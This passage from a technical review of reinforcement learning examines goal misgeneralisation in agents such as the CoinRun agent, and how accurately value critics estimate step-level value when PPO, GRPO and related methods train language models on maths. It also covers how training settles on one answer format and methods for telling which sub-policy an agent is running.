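- In keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

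Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them as if pursuing a different goal, so it earns little reward. The training reward was correct in all four games, but it did not favour the intended goal over the substitute.

They then compared the CoinRun critic's average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the end wall.

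If the actor had learned the same association, it would stay near the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through it. The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the actor behaved as if its goal were to move right, and the critic gave its highest values to being at the wall.

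Langosco and colleagues conclude that actors and critics tend to generalise differently, even though the two in this experiment shared most of a network. Part of the mismatch may have a simpler cause, which is that training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so neither part learned what to do beyond that point. The critic may still have shaped the actor earlier, during training. High values near the wall would have reinforced moving right, and the actor could have learned that habit without learning where to stop.

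The critic's lack of response to the coin is also separate from the actor's. A critic predicts the return of the actor it is paired with, so if the actor ignores a coin in the middle of a level, even a perfect critic should value that coin only for the chance that the actor runs into it. The estimate at an end wall with no coin is a clearer mistake, because an agent that has already passed the coin will probably earn nothing there.

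### Later tests

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that kept moving or jumping right reached it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and other hazards, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

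Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, which could mean the coin had a weak effect on the agent. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the teams used different baselines. The definition allows such disagreements because Langosco and colleagues never formally specify how low the reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

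Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. They generated two candidate rewards from unlabelled images of the new levels, had a person choose one, and trained the agent further on it. Their company owns the method, so other researchers can't easily check it.

The agent's failure may begin with what it perceives. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert policy for its next move whenever it was unsure. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. They then trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper that saw the screen had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received the agent's own late-stage features had it ask 6.1% of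 the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. Their evidence comes only from the network's second-to-last layer, so earlier layers may represent it. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese, but it was trained with the cheese in varying positions.

Varied training helps, but how much variety an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agent by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar grid games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute required different behaviour. In versions of the first maze and of keys and chests, agents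 needed about 10% of the levels to be of this kind to learn the intended goal. In the third game, where a dish usually marked the cheese's position, 1% was enough.

When only a small share of levels separates the goals, training corrects the agent only weakly. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails completely in 1% of levels loses at most 0.01 on average. In the two-strategy formula, this makes Q(A) − Q(B) a hundred times smaller than if every level separated the goals. If the actor also pursues the intended goal only 1% of the time, it learns about 64,000 times more slowly than it would if it started at even odds and every level separated the goals. Real networks can distinguish between levels, so this figure only illustrates how the two effects multiply.

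Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this by training more often on levels with high regret, where the agent fell furthest short of the maximum possible return. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. Their best version calculated the maximum return exactly and was highly robust at every percentage of such levels they tried, down to 0.001%. But in keys and chests, a version that estimated the maximum return from the highest return seen so far did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better it could have done there, and this error in estimated value affected which levels the agent practised on.

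Agents also differ in which substitute they learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them new. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of the gem result in the second maze. The preference for yellow therefore doesn't show that such agents generally follow colour.

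The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of held-out test pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This accuracy doesn't show that the agents' networks compute such scores, and the same caution applies to the bids in shard theory.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new target's other feature. This fits the two-strategy formula, because an agent that already reaches the new target by its shape gains little reward from also learning its colour.

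### Does reward become the agent's aim?

In the two-strategy example, Q(A) − Q(B) determines how training changes θ, but the trained policy chooses using only θ. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues more broadly that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that the trained agent need not represent or seek reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

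In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment, such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records a reply from the writer Gwern Branwen, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, supports his view. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses a trained network to estimate how likely each is to lead to a win, so these estimates still help determine its choices after training ends.

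Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the training algorithm with the policy it produces. PPO adjusts a network to increase reward, but that alone doesn't determine what the network computes when it acts. *Two notions of a goal* adds that training and acting are fully separate only if learning stops. If an agent keeps updating its policy from reward while it works, a critic can still change its later choices. Removing the critic also doesn't prove that no value estimates remain, because the actor could have learned to estimate returns in its own network.

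CoinRun can't show whether a PPO agent seeks reward in Turner's sense, because reaching the coin both completes the task and earns the reward, so an agent that ran past the coin missed both. To test his claim directly, researchers would need to let an agent choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task.

Choosing moves by value would not have gotten the CoinRun agent to the coin either. An agent that used the same critic, accurately predicted the result of each move, and sought the highest estimate would have stopped at the permeable wall instead of running through it.

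## How do value estimates and competing strategies behave in language models?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems normally answers questions without its critic, which produces the value estimates, so these estimates affect its behaviour mainly through training. Researchers can check them unusually well by restarting the model from any partial answer and counting how often it succeeds. Since 2024, such tests have repeatedly found that the standard critic distinguishes easy questions from hard ones but is poor at distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

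### A partial answer as a state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is that text with the token added, so the environment itself involves no chance.

In the usual set-up for maths, the reward is zero until the answer is complete. A program then checks the final result and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The discount is 1. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the model will end up with the right result if it continues from there, and the advantage of a token is the change it makes to that probability:

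Adv(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. If it writes a key insight that raises its chance to 90%, that step has an advantage of +0.50. Routine algebra that leaves the chance at 90% has an advantage of zero, and a slip that cuts it to 5% has an advantage of −0.85. But the reward is a single number for the whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, and it doesn't show which step led to success or failure.

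In PPO, the critic estimates these intermediate values. It is usually another language model, often about as large as the actor, with its final layer changed to output a single number. For an actor with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data structures needed to train it take up about 112 gigabytes of memory.

### Replacing the critic with a group average

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward R is compared with the group's:

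Adv = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in the right answers gets +1.73 and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

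The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the question before the model has written anything. GRPO has no estimate for any later state, so it can't assign credit within an answer. If the model makes a slip and later corrects it, training reinforces the slip as strongly as the correction. Slips should still appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so their effects can average out over many answers, but learning is noisier.

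GRPO still often performs well. This may be because credit for individual steps matters less than reinforcement learning theory suggests, or because PPO's critic provided little of that credit to begin with.

### Testing the critic against Monte Carlo values

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the second explanation in *VinePPO* (2025). They trained DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition problems. For each reasoning step they checked, they ran 256 continuations from that point and used the success rate as an estimate of the true value, with a small sampling error.

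The critic scored well on explained variance, a common measure of how much of the variation in returns its predictions account for, with values between 0.7 and 0.9. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value up to 65% of the time, but it often rated hopeless states as promising and promising ones as hopeless. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same partial answer, the critic gave the best one its highest estimate about as often as random guessing would for most of training.

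These results are compatible because questions differ greatly in difficulty, while most single steps barely change the chance of success. A critic that only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones can explain much of the variation in returns, but it would be poor at choosing the next step.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with Monte Carlo estimates during training, using nine continuations from each reasoning step. These estimates identified the best of the five steps much more reliably, so the steps differed enough to be ranked. The resulting method, VinePPO, beat both PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took up to twice as long with the 7-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO needed about 2.8 times fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy, and about a third less time overall. Since PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, this is good evidence that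 crediting individual steps helps.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) introduced the State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare ways of estimating these values. They kept the actor fixed so that its true values couldn't change while the critic was learning them. The actor was an open Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The main test used about 5,000 partial answers to about 1,000 maths problems. The table gives the estimates' average absolute difference from Monte Carlo values.

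| Value estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 answers to the question | 0.164 |
| PPO critic, on data it hadn't trained on | 0.161 |
| PPO critic, on data it had trained on | 0.152 |
| Numca | 0.136 |

On new data, the critic was hardly more accurate than the group average, which GRPO computes without a critic. In most states, the two estimates were nearly equal. The Monte Carlo values used as the reference came from only 20 continuations each, so part of every error in the table is noise in those values. That noise doesn't explain why the critic's estimates stayed so close to the group average.

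Numca, one of the alternatives that Chen, Dong and colleagues propose, uses the numbers in an answer as milestones. It groups partial answers to the same question that contain the same numbers so far, and estimates their value as the average reward of the answers in that group. Adding it to GRPO raised a small maths model's scores by one to three percentage points on five of six benchmarks and lowered them slightly on the sixth. On multiple-choice science questions, where numbers are less informative, its value estimates were no better than GRPO's group average. Their other method, Hista, compares the network's internal activations instead of numbers, and also works outside maths.

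### Why the estimates come out flat

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues studied how the critic's value estimates change within an answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems and estimated the true values at 19 points along each of 64 answers by sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true values often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimates hardly moved, a pattern they call *value flattening*.

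Part of their explanation comes from the critic's training target. When the full return is the target and the only reward comes at the end, every state in an answer has the same target, R. If the critic's estimates along an answer of T tokens are v₁ to v_T, with average v̄, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

This follows from writing vₜ − R as (v̄ − R) + (vₜ − v̄) and expanding the square. The cross term disappears because the differences from the average sum to zero. The first term on the right is smallest when the critic's average estimate matches the answer's outcome. The second is the variance of its estimates within the answer, which penalizes the critic whenever its estimates change.

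Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at the start of a problem, and its first step either raises this to 90% or lowers it to 10%, equally often. In a correct answer that took the good step, a critic with the true values predicts 0.5 and then 0.9. Its mean squared error against the final outcome of 1 is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, where 0.3 is the gap between its average prediction and 1, and 0.2 is the standard deviation of its predictions. If it had predicted 0.7 both times, its average would be the same but its variance would be zero, so its error would be only 0.09.

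True values still give a lower average error than flat estimates. The critic can't know at the start which step will follow, so it must give the opening state the same estimate in every answer. If it predicts 0.5 throughout, its average squared error over many answers is 0.25. With the true values, the error is 0.25 at the start and 0.09 after the first step, an average of 0.17. *TPPO*, a later paper on the same problem, proves in general that the true value minimises the expected squared error in every state. The variance penalty alone therefore can't explain flattening in a critic with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

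A real critic may see a particular partial answer only once, with a single outcome. Neighbouring states also differ by only one token, and Li and colleagues found that the critic represents them similarly and that training on them pushes its weights in similar directions. Training on thousands of such states in one answer therefore repeatedly pushes all their estimates towards that answer's outcome.

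The researchers saw a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. True values are available for every square, and the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew. The training settings stayed the same, so the critic may also have had less experience of each square in the larger mazes.

### Training the critic on three states

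The proposed remedy, SP³O, changes only which states the critic trains on. It uses the states 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer instead of every token, plus one at 95% in answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still estimates a value at every token for the actor's training.

With this change, the critic's squared error in tracking value within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The critic trained on these same points, so the figures don't directly measure its accuracy elsewhere. The researchers also plotted whole answers to six example questions, and in those plots the critic's estimates followed the Monte Carlo values more closely than PPO's did.

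The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and on six benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning.

| Model size | Benchmarks | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | SP³O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Maths | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion | Other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion | Maths | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion | Other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain over PPO was seven to eight percentage points for the smaller model but only about two for the larger one.

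Tests with the smaller model suggest why the method works. Training on three, four or eight states gave similar results, while training on 16 or 64 lowered performance to near PPO's. But three randomly placed states gave a maths score of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random placement reduces the number of estimates under the variance penalty just as much, so a smaller penalty can't be the main reason for the gain. Spacing, or reliable coverage of the later part of the answer, seems to matter more. Leaving out the extra state near the end of long answers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points but raised the rate of repetitive answers from 1% to 18%.

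### What a flat critic costs

The harm from flat estimates depends on how the actor's training uses them. Suppose the critic predicts the same value c throughout an answer. With generalised advantage estimation and a discount of 1, every TD error except the last is zero, and a token d steps from the end has an advantage of λᵈ(R − c).

At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end gets only 0.6% of the final signal, so the beginning of a long answer gets almost no training. At λ = 1, which Li and colleagues used, every token gets R − c. GRPO gives the same credit, apart from its scaling, so the critic adds almost nothing while using a lot of memory.

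With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise without biasing the average update. In a wrong answer, for example, the model might have an 80% chance of success until a slip cuts it to 5%. An accurate critic gives the slip an advantage of −0.80 and the tokens after it −0.05. If the critic instead predicts 0.4 throughout, every token gets −0.40, so training discourages sensible work after the slip as strongly as the slip itself.

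In a wrong answer, even the accurate critic gives −0.80 to the good tokens before the slip. But for every wrong answer with that beginning, there are on average four right ones that each give those tokens +0.20, so the effects cancel. With a flat critic, the cancellation takes more answers, and a language model may never write the same long beginning twice.

PPO can also turn some of this noise into bias. It uses each batch of answers for more than one update and limits how much each token's probability can change. Errors in the critic can affect which tokens reach that limit, so the errors no longer cancel exactly.

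### Estimating changes in value directly

If the critic misses changes in value, it could learn the changes themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues took this approach in *TPPO* (October 2026). They first measured how often PPO's critic got even the direction of a change right. At five points in the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they took 512 answers, estimated the true values at nine places in each, and checked whether the critic's estimates rose and fell with the true values.

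The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with about 50% for random guessing. In one answer, the model's chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when it wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, but the critic's estimate rose by 4 points.

The new critic in Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds each estimate from the previous one, using a consequence of Bayes' rule. If V is a probability of success, its odds are V/(1 − V). When the model writes token *a*, the odds change by a simple factor:

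new odds = old odds × Pr(a | success) / Pr(a | failure)

Here Pr(a | success) is how often the model writes *a* at this point in answers that turn out right, and Pr(a | failure) is how often it does so in answers that turn out wrong. A value of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. A token that is four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones raises the odds to 4 and the value to 0.80. Another such token raises the odds to 16 and the value to 0.94.

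Taking logarithms turns the factors into amounts to add. The TPPO critic outputs one amount per token, adds up the amounts so far, and converts the total back into a probability. It still learns only from the final outcome, so its amounts are not guaranteed to match the true ones.

TPPO raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached 35.4% and 38.5%, respectively. The critic improved much less. When the researchers trained different critics for the same fixed actor, the new design got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss.

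This improvement in direction seems too small to explain such large gains in accuracy. During full training, the difference in direction was larger, at four to seven percentage points, and the TPPO critic's estimates were also closer to the true values on average. TPPO also depended on its loss function, cross-entropy, which is standard for predicting probabilities. With squared error instead, the method got worse early in training and never recovered.

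Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's, but this probably shows little about tracking. They calculated the advantage as R minus the estimate, where R is either 0 or 1. Any estimate between 0 and 1 therefore gives a right answer a positive advantage and a wrong answer a negative one, even if the estimate never changes. TPPO's estimates always lie in that range, while an ordinary critic's can fall outside it.

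Several researchers worked on both TPPO and SP³O, so the two studies aren't independent. The earlier tests, by separate teams using different models, point to the same weakness. None of the four studies tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence about critics comes from maths.

### Do a few neurons encode expected success?

An actor may also contain its own value estimates. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, February 2026) claimed that a small set of "value neurons" encodes a language model's estimate of its chance of success. A neuron here is one of the thousands of activations that each layer passes on.

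Researchers trained a probe on one layer's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then removed neurons from the probe's input, starting with those it weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons left, even when it used only activations from the question, before the model had begun to answer.

Those predictions were modestly accurate. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the neurons. At the end of an answer, when much more information is available, the neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

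To test whether the model uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tried four layers separately, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average. When they set the same number of random neurons to zero, accuracy was 74.6%. The table shows the effect in one layer on three reasoning benchmarks and two tests of factual recall, PopQA and EntityQuestions.

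| | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (%) | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 42.6 | 27.2 |
| Value neurons set to zero (%) | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 24.2 |

The model's reasoning clearly depends on these neurons, but that doesn't show that it depends on them because they encode value. They may carry other information that happens to predict success. Damage to any important neuron could also build up over a long solution while barely affecting a short factual answer. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and note that different training data might pick out different neurons, and that some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activations. However, when they set several other groups of unusual neurons in one layer to zero, it did much less damage.

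A more direct test would raise or lower the encoded value without otherwise disturbing the model, and check whether the model changes strategy, for example by abandoning a line of reasoning when the value is low. Setting neurons to zero can't show whether the model responds to the value in this way.

The same study also tested a selector that does choose by an internal estimate. A second probe learned to predict how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. The model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and the selector kept the one that the probe rated highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice among the four was random. So the activations contain information that could guide a choice between steps, whether or not the model uses it that way by itself.

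### How training settles on one way of answering

A language model can often solve the same problem in several ways, such as writing a short program or reasoning in prose. Each way is a sub-policy that controls a whole answer. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) studied how reinforcement learning selects among them.

Most studies start from models whose original training data is secret, so nobody can trace a way of answering to its source. Zhao and colleagues instead trained their own small models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The training text included worked solutions from three collections, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs, written in a different style in each collection, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are prose. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on school maths problems,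 with a reward of 1 for a right answer, and tracked how often the models used each format.

In every mixture tested, one format quickly became dominant during reinforcement learning. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections was writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs before it finished its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during that period. The dominant format was usually the one that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning, even if it was not the most common. For example, TinyGSM became dominant in one model that had initially given 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and only 28% in the TinyGSM format.

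The two-strategy formula predicts this. Credit for individual steps matters little here because the model commits to a format near the start, so it is enough to compare each whole answer's reward with the group average. Suppose programs make up a fifth of the answers and are right 60% of the time, while the rest are prose and are right 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.36, which gives programs an average advantage of +0.24 and prose −0.06, so training shifts the model towards programs.

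The model didn't always settle on the more accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data, the formats' initial shares were similar to before, and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. But this time the model switched almost entirely to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell as it did.

The two-strategy formula can't produce this result if the updates are exact and each format's accuracy stays fixed, because the better strategy then always gains. One format could overtake the other by improving faster with practice, but overall accuracy should then have risen. Noise in the updates, errors in PPO's critic, or interference between formats that share weights could push a model towards the worse format. The recorded shares and accuracies don't show which did.

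The best format also depends on the model. With the same training text, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, its least common format at the start, and ended up more accurate than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger network was better able to reach correct answers in prose, while the smaller one relied on simple, predictable programs.

By the end of training, concentrating on one format had slightly reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Average accuracy does not show this decline. Suppose programs never solve a certain problem and prose solves it 5% of the time. If a fifth of the answers are in prose, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 47%, but it drops to zero once prose disappears. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept some prose answers and prevented the decline, while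 single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same.

Choosing a format doesn't account for all the improvement either. Reinforcement learning also made a model trained only on TinyGSM solutions more accurate. Its programs followed that dataset's conventions more consistently after this training, for example by repeating the question in a note at the top.

### Long reasoning or a direct answer

A model may also have to choose between reasoning at length and answering at once. This resembles the delivery robot's choice between the door and the locker, except that with a discount of 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward. If long reasoning takes 2,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, and a direct answer takes 50 tokens and is right 70% of the time, training favours long reasoning. If both are right 99% of the time, training puts almost no pressure on the model to choose the shorter one.

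A small penalty per token changes this. At 0.0001 per token, long reasoning is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and a direct answer is worth 0.70 − 0.005 = 0.695, so the direct answer is better. The two are equal at a penalty of about 0.00005 per token. Adding such a penalty can therefore change the model's best choice, much as a lower discount did for the robot.

How the critic learns, as well as the reward, can affect the length of a model's answers. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, models trained with SP³O wrote longer answers than those trained with ordinary PPO, although both received the same reward and differed only in how their critics learned.

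To make this choice well for each question, a model would need to estimate how much reasoning would *help*, which is the difference between the value of reasoning first and the value of answering directly. Xu and colleagues suggest using value neurons to decide how much computation to use on a question, but a low expected success rate doesn't show whether more computation would help. When a direct answer has a 10% chance of being right, long reasoning is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 80% but wasted if the chance stays at 10%.

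## How can one find out which sub-policy is in control, and why?

If the routes to the locker and the door both begin with a left turn, watching the delivery robot turn left doesn't reveal where it is going. Even when it arrives at the door, an observer doesn't know why it went there. Its objective may favour the door, the robot may overestimate the door's value, or its sub-policy for the locker may have become so poor that the door really is better. To tell these cases apart, researchers test behaviour in specially built situations, measure true values, examine the agent's internals and rerun parts of its training.

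### Making the sub-policies disagree

An observation helps identify the active sub-policy only if some candidates make it more likely than others. Suppose sub-policies A (the locker) and B (the door) both turn left out of the depot 95% of the time. Even a hundred left turns there leave the odds between them unchanged. At the next junction, A goes left 90% of the time and B only 10%, so a left turn multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. If the same sub-policy is in control on two trips, a left turn at that junction on both trips multiplies the odds by 81.

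Researchers build situations in which the candidate sub-policies would produce different actions. In CoinRun, they did this by moving the coin. In the original levels, an agent that pursued the coin and one that just ran right would have behaved alike, however many levels they played.

A test situation can also be unfamiliar to the agent, and then both candidate sub-policies may behave unusually. If someone moves the locker and the robot drives to the locker's old site, the robot may be running A with an outdated map, or something nobody had listed as a candidate. Changing one thing at a time helps, such as moving the locker in one test and closing its street in another.

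The reason for a choice is harder to infer from behaviour. Suppose the locker stays two steps away while a tester moves the door further off. A greedy robot with a discount of 0.95 and correct estimates switches to the locker once the door is 12 steps away. One with a discount of 0.9 that always overrates the door by 15% switches at 9 steps, so the tester can tell the two apart. But a robot with a discount of 0.9 that overrates the door by 60% also switches at 12 steps, so the tester can't distinguish it from the robot with correct estimates.

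When an agent has an explicit selector, researchers can read its choices directly. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an agent choosing among 18 single actions and 10 options in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers passed stored screens through the network and counted how often it preferred an option in each room. Uniform random choice would select an option 10/28 of the time, or about 36%. After discovering a new room, the agent came to prefer options there. Such a count shows what the selector prefers, but not whether the preference is right. Ammoura and colleagues also caution that the longer duration of options in their experiments doesn't show that the options had specialised in different tasks.

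### Measuring true values by repeated runs

Researchers can check whether a choice was a mistake by estimating each sub-policy's value. They reset the agent to the same state many times, force it to start one sub-policy, and let it behave normally once that sub-policy ends. The average return over these runs is the Monte Carlo estimate of that sub-policy's value in that state.

This average has a sampling error. For an outcome that is either success or failure, with success probability p, the standard error after n runs is

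√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 runs and 0.03 with 256. Three and five successes out of 8 are both within one standard error of 50%, so 8 runs can only separate very good sub-policies from very bad ones.

Comparing two sub-policies takes more runs than measuring one. The difference contains the noise of both averages, so its standard error is √2 times that of either average if the runs are independent and equally noisy. The difference is also often much smaller than either value. With a margin of two standard errors, measuring a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes 100 runs, while detecting a difference of 5 points takes 800 runs of each sub-policy.

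Giving both sub-policies the same starting conditions and the same chance events can reduce the number of runs needed. If their returns are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.8, this pairing cuts the number to a fifth.

The runs must start from the same state, or a difference in outcome may come from the state instead of the choice. In a robot experiment, *RetraQ* (2026) grouped runs by the robot's starting joint positions, varied only the first chunk of actions, and compared outcomes only within a group. It discarded 28 of the 300 runs because a person had intervened partway and two because the first chunk was incomplete. The remaining 270 fell into four groups of 30 to 105 runs. In one group, the actions varied too little for a comparison to be informative.

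### Why training returns are a poor check

An agent already collects returns while it trains, so using them as the check requires no extra episodes. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how reliable they are. They trained PPO agents on seven simulated control tasks, 30 times each, and measured each successive policy's return over 500 separate episodes as a reference. They compared this with two estimates that use fewer episodes, the average return over the latest 50 training episodes and the average over five new validation episodes, which the agent didn't learn from.

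The validation estimates followed the reference closely, including its sudden drops. The training estimates were smoother, and often missed a drop or registered it late. Echevarrieta and colleagues give several reasons:

- The latest 50 training episodes may come from several earlier versions of the policy.
- The agent adds random exploration during training, so its returns describe slightly different behaviour.
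- The training episodes start from different states for each policy, which makes comparisons noisier.
- The agent has already used the same episodes to adjust its policy, so they may flatter the result.

Averaging over more training episodes reduces the noise but includes episodes from older policies. In two of the tasks, averaging over more episodes sometimes moved the estimate further from the reference.

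Even five validation episodes were enough to rank the policies fairly well. The rank correlation with the reference ranking, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.84 in a lunar landing task to 0.98 in a hopping task. But these policies ranged from untrained to fully trained, so many were easy to tell apart. Ranking two sub-policies of similar value would take more episodes.

### Splitting a value by kind of reward

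Repeated runs can show that an agent overrates the door without showing what it expects to find there. If the reward is a sum of several kinds, the agent can learn a separate value for each kind. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. For each kind of reward *c*, they calculate

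Δ_c = Q_c(s, chosen action) − Q_c(s, alternative)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it. Suppose a delivery robot with five kinds of reward chooses the door and has these estimates:

| Kind of reward | Door | Locker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery fee | 4.8 | 3.6 | +1.2 |
| Tip | 0.9 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Customer rating | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Battery use | −1.7 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
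| Traffic risk | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.6 |

When there are many kinds of reward, a full list is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Its positive part is the smallest set of reasons for the choice that outweighs all the reasons against it. Here the reasons against total 1.7, so the fee alone (1.2) doesn't outweigh them, but the fee and the tip together (2.1) do.

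The negative part shows why all of those positive reasons are needed. Without the smaller one, the tip, their total is only 1.2. The smallest set of reasons against the choice that outweighs 1.2 is battery use alone (1.3). The short explanation is therefore that the robot expects a higher fee and a tip, which together make up for the extra battery use. This explanation leaves out the rating and the traffic risk.

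The separate values must all describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each one using the next action with the highest *total* value, and prove that every component converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table and the agent has enough experience. When each component was instead trained with its own Q-learning, the agent could get stuck, as in the earlier example of the two goals. In one small grid, it stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate estimates showed that it avoided the treasure, which would have ended the episode, because it expected to collect some gold elsewhere, though it never went to get that gold.

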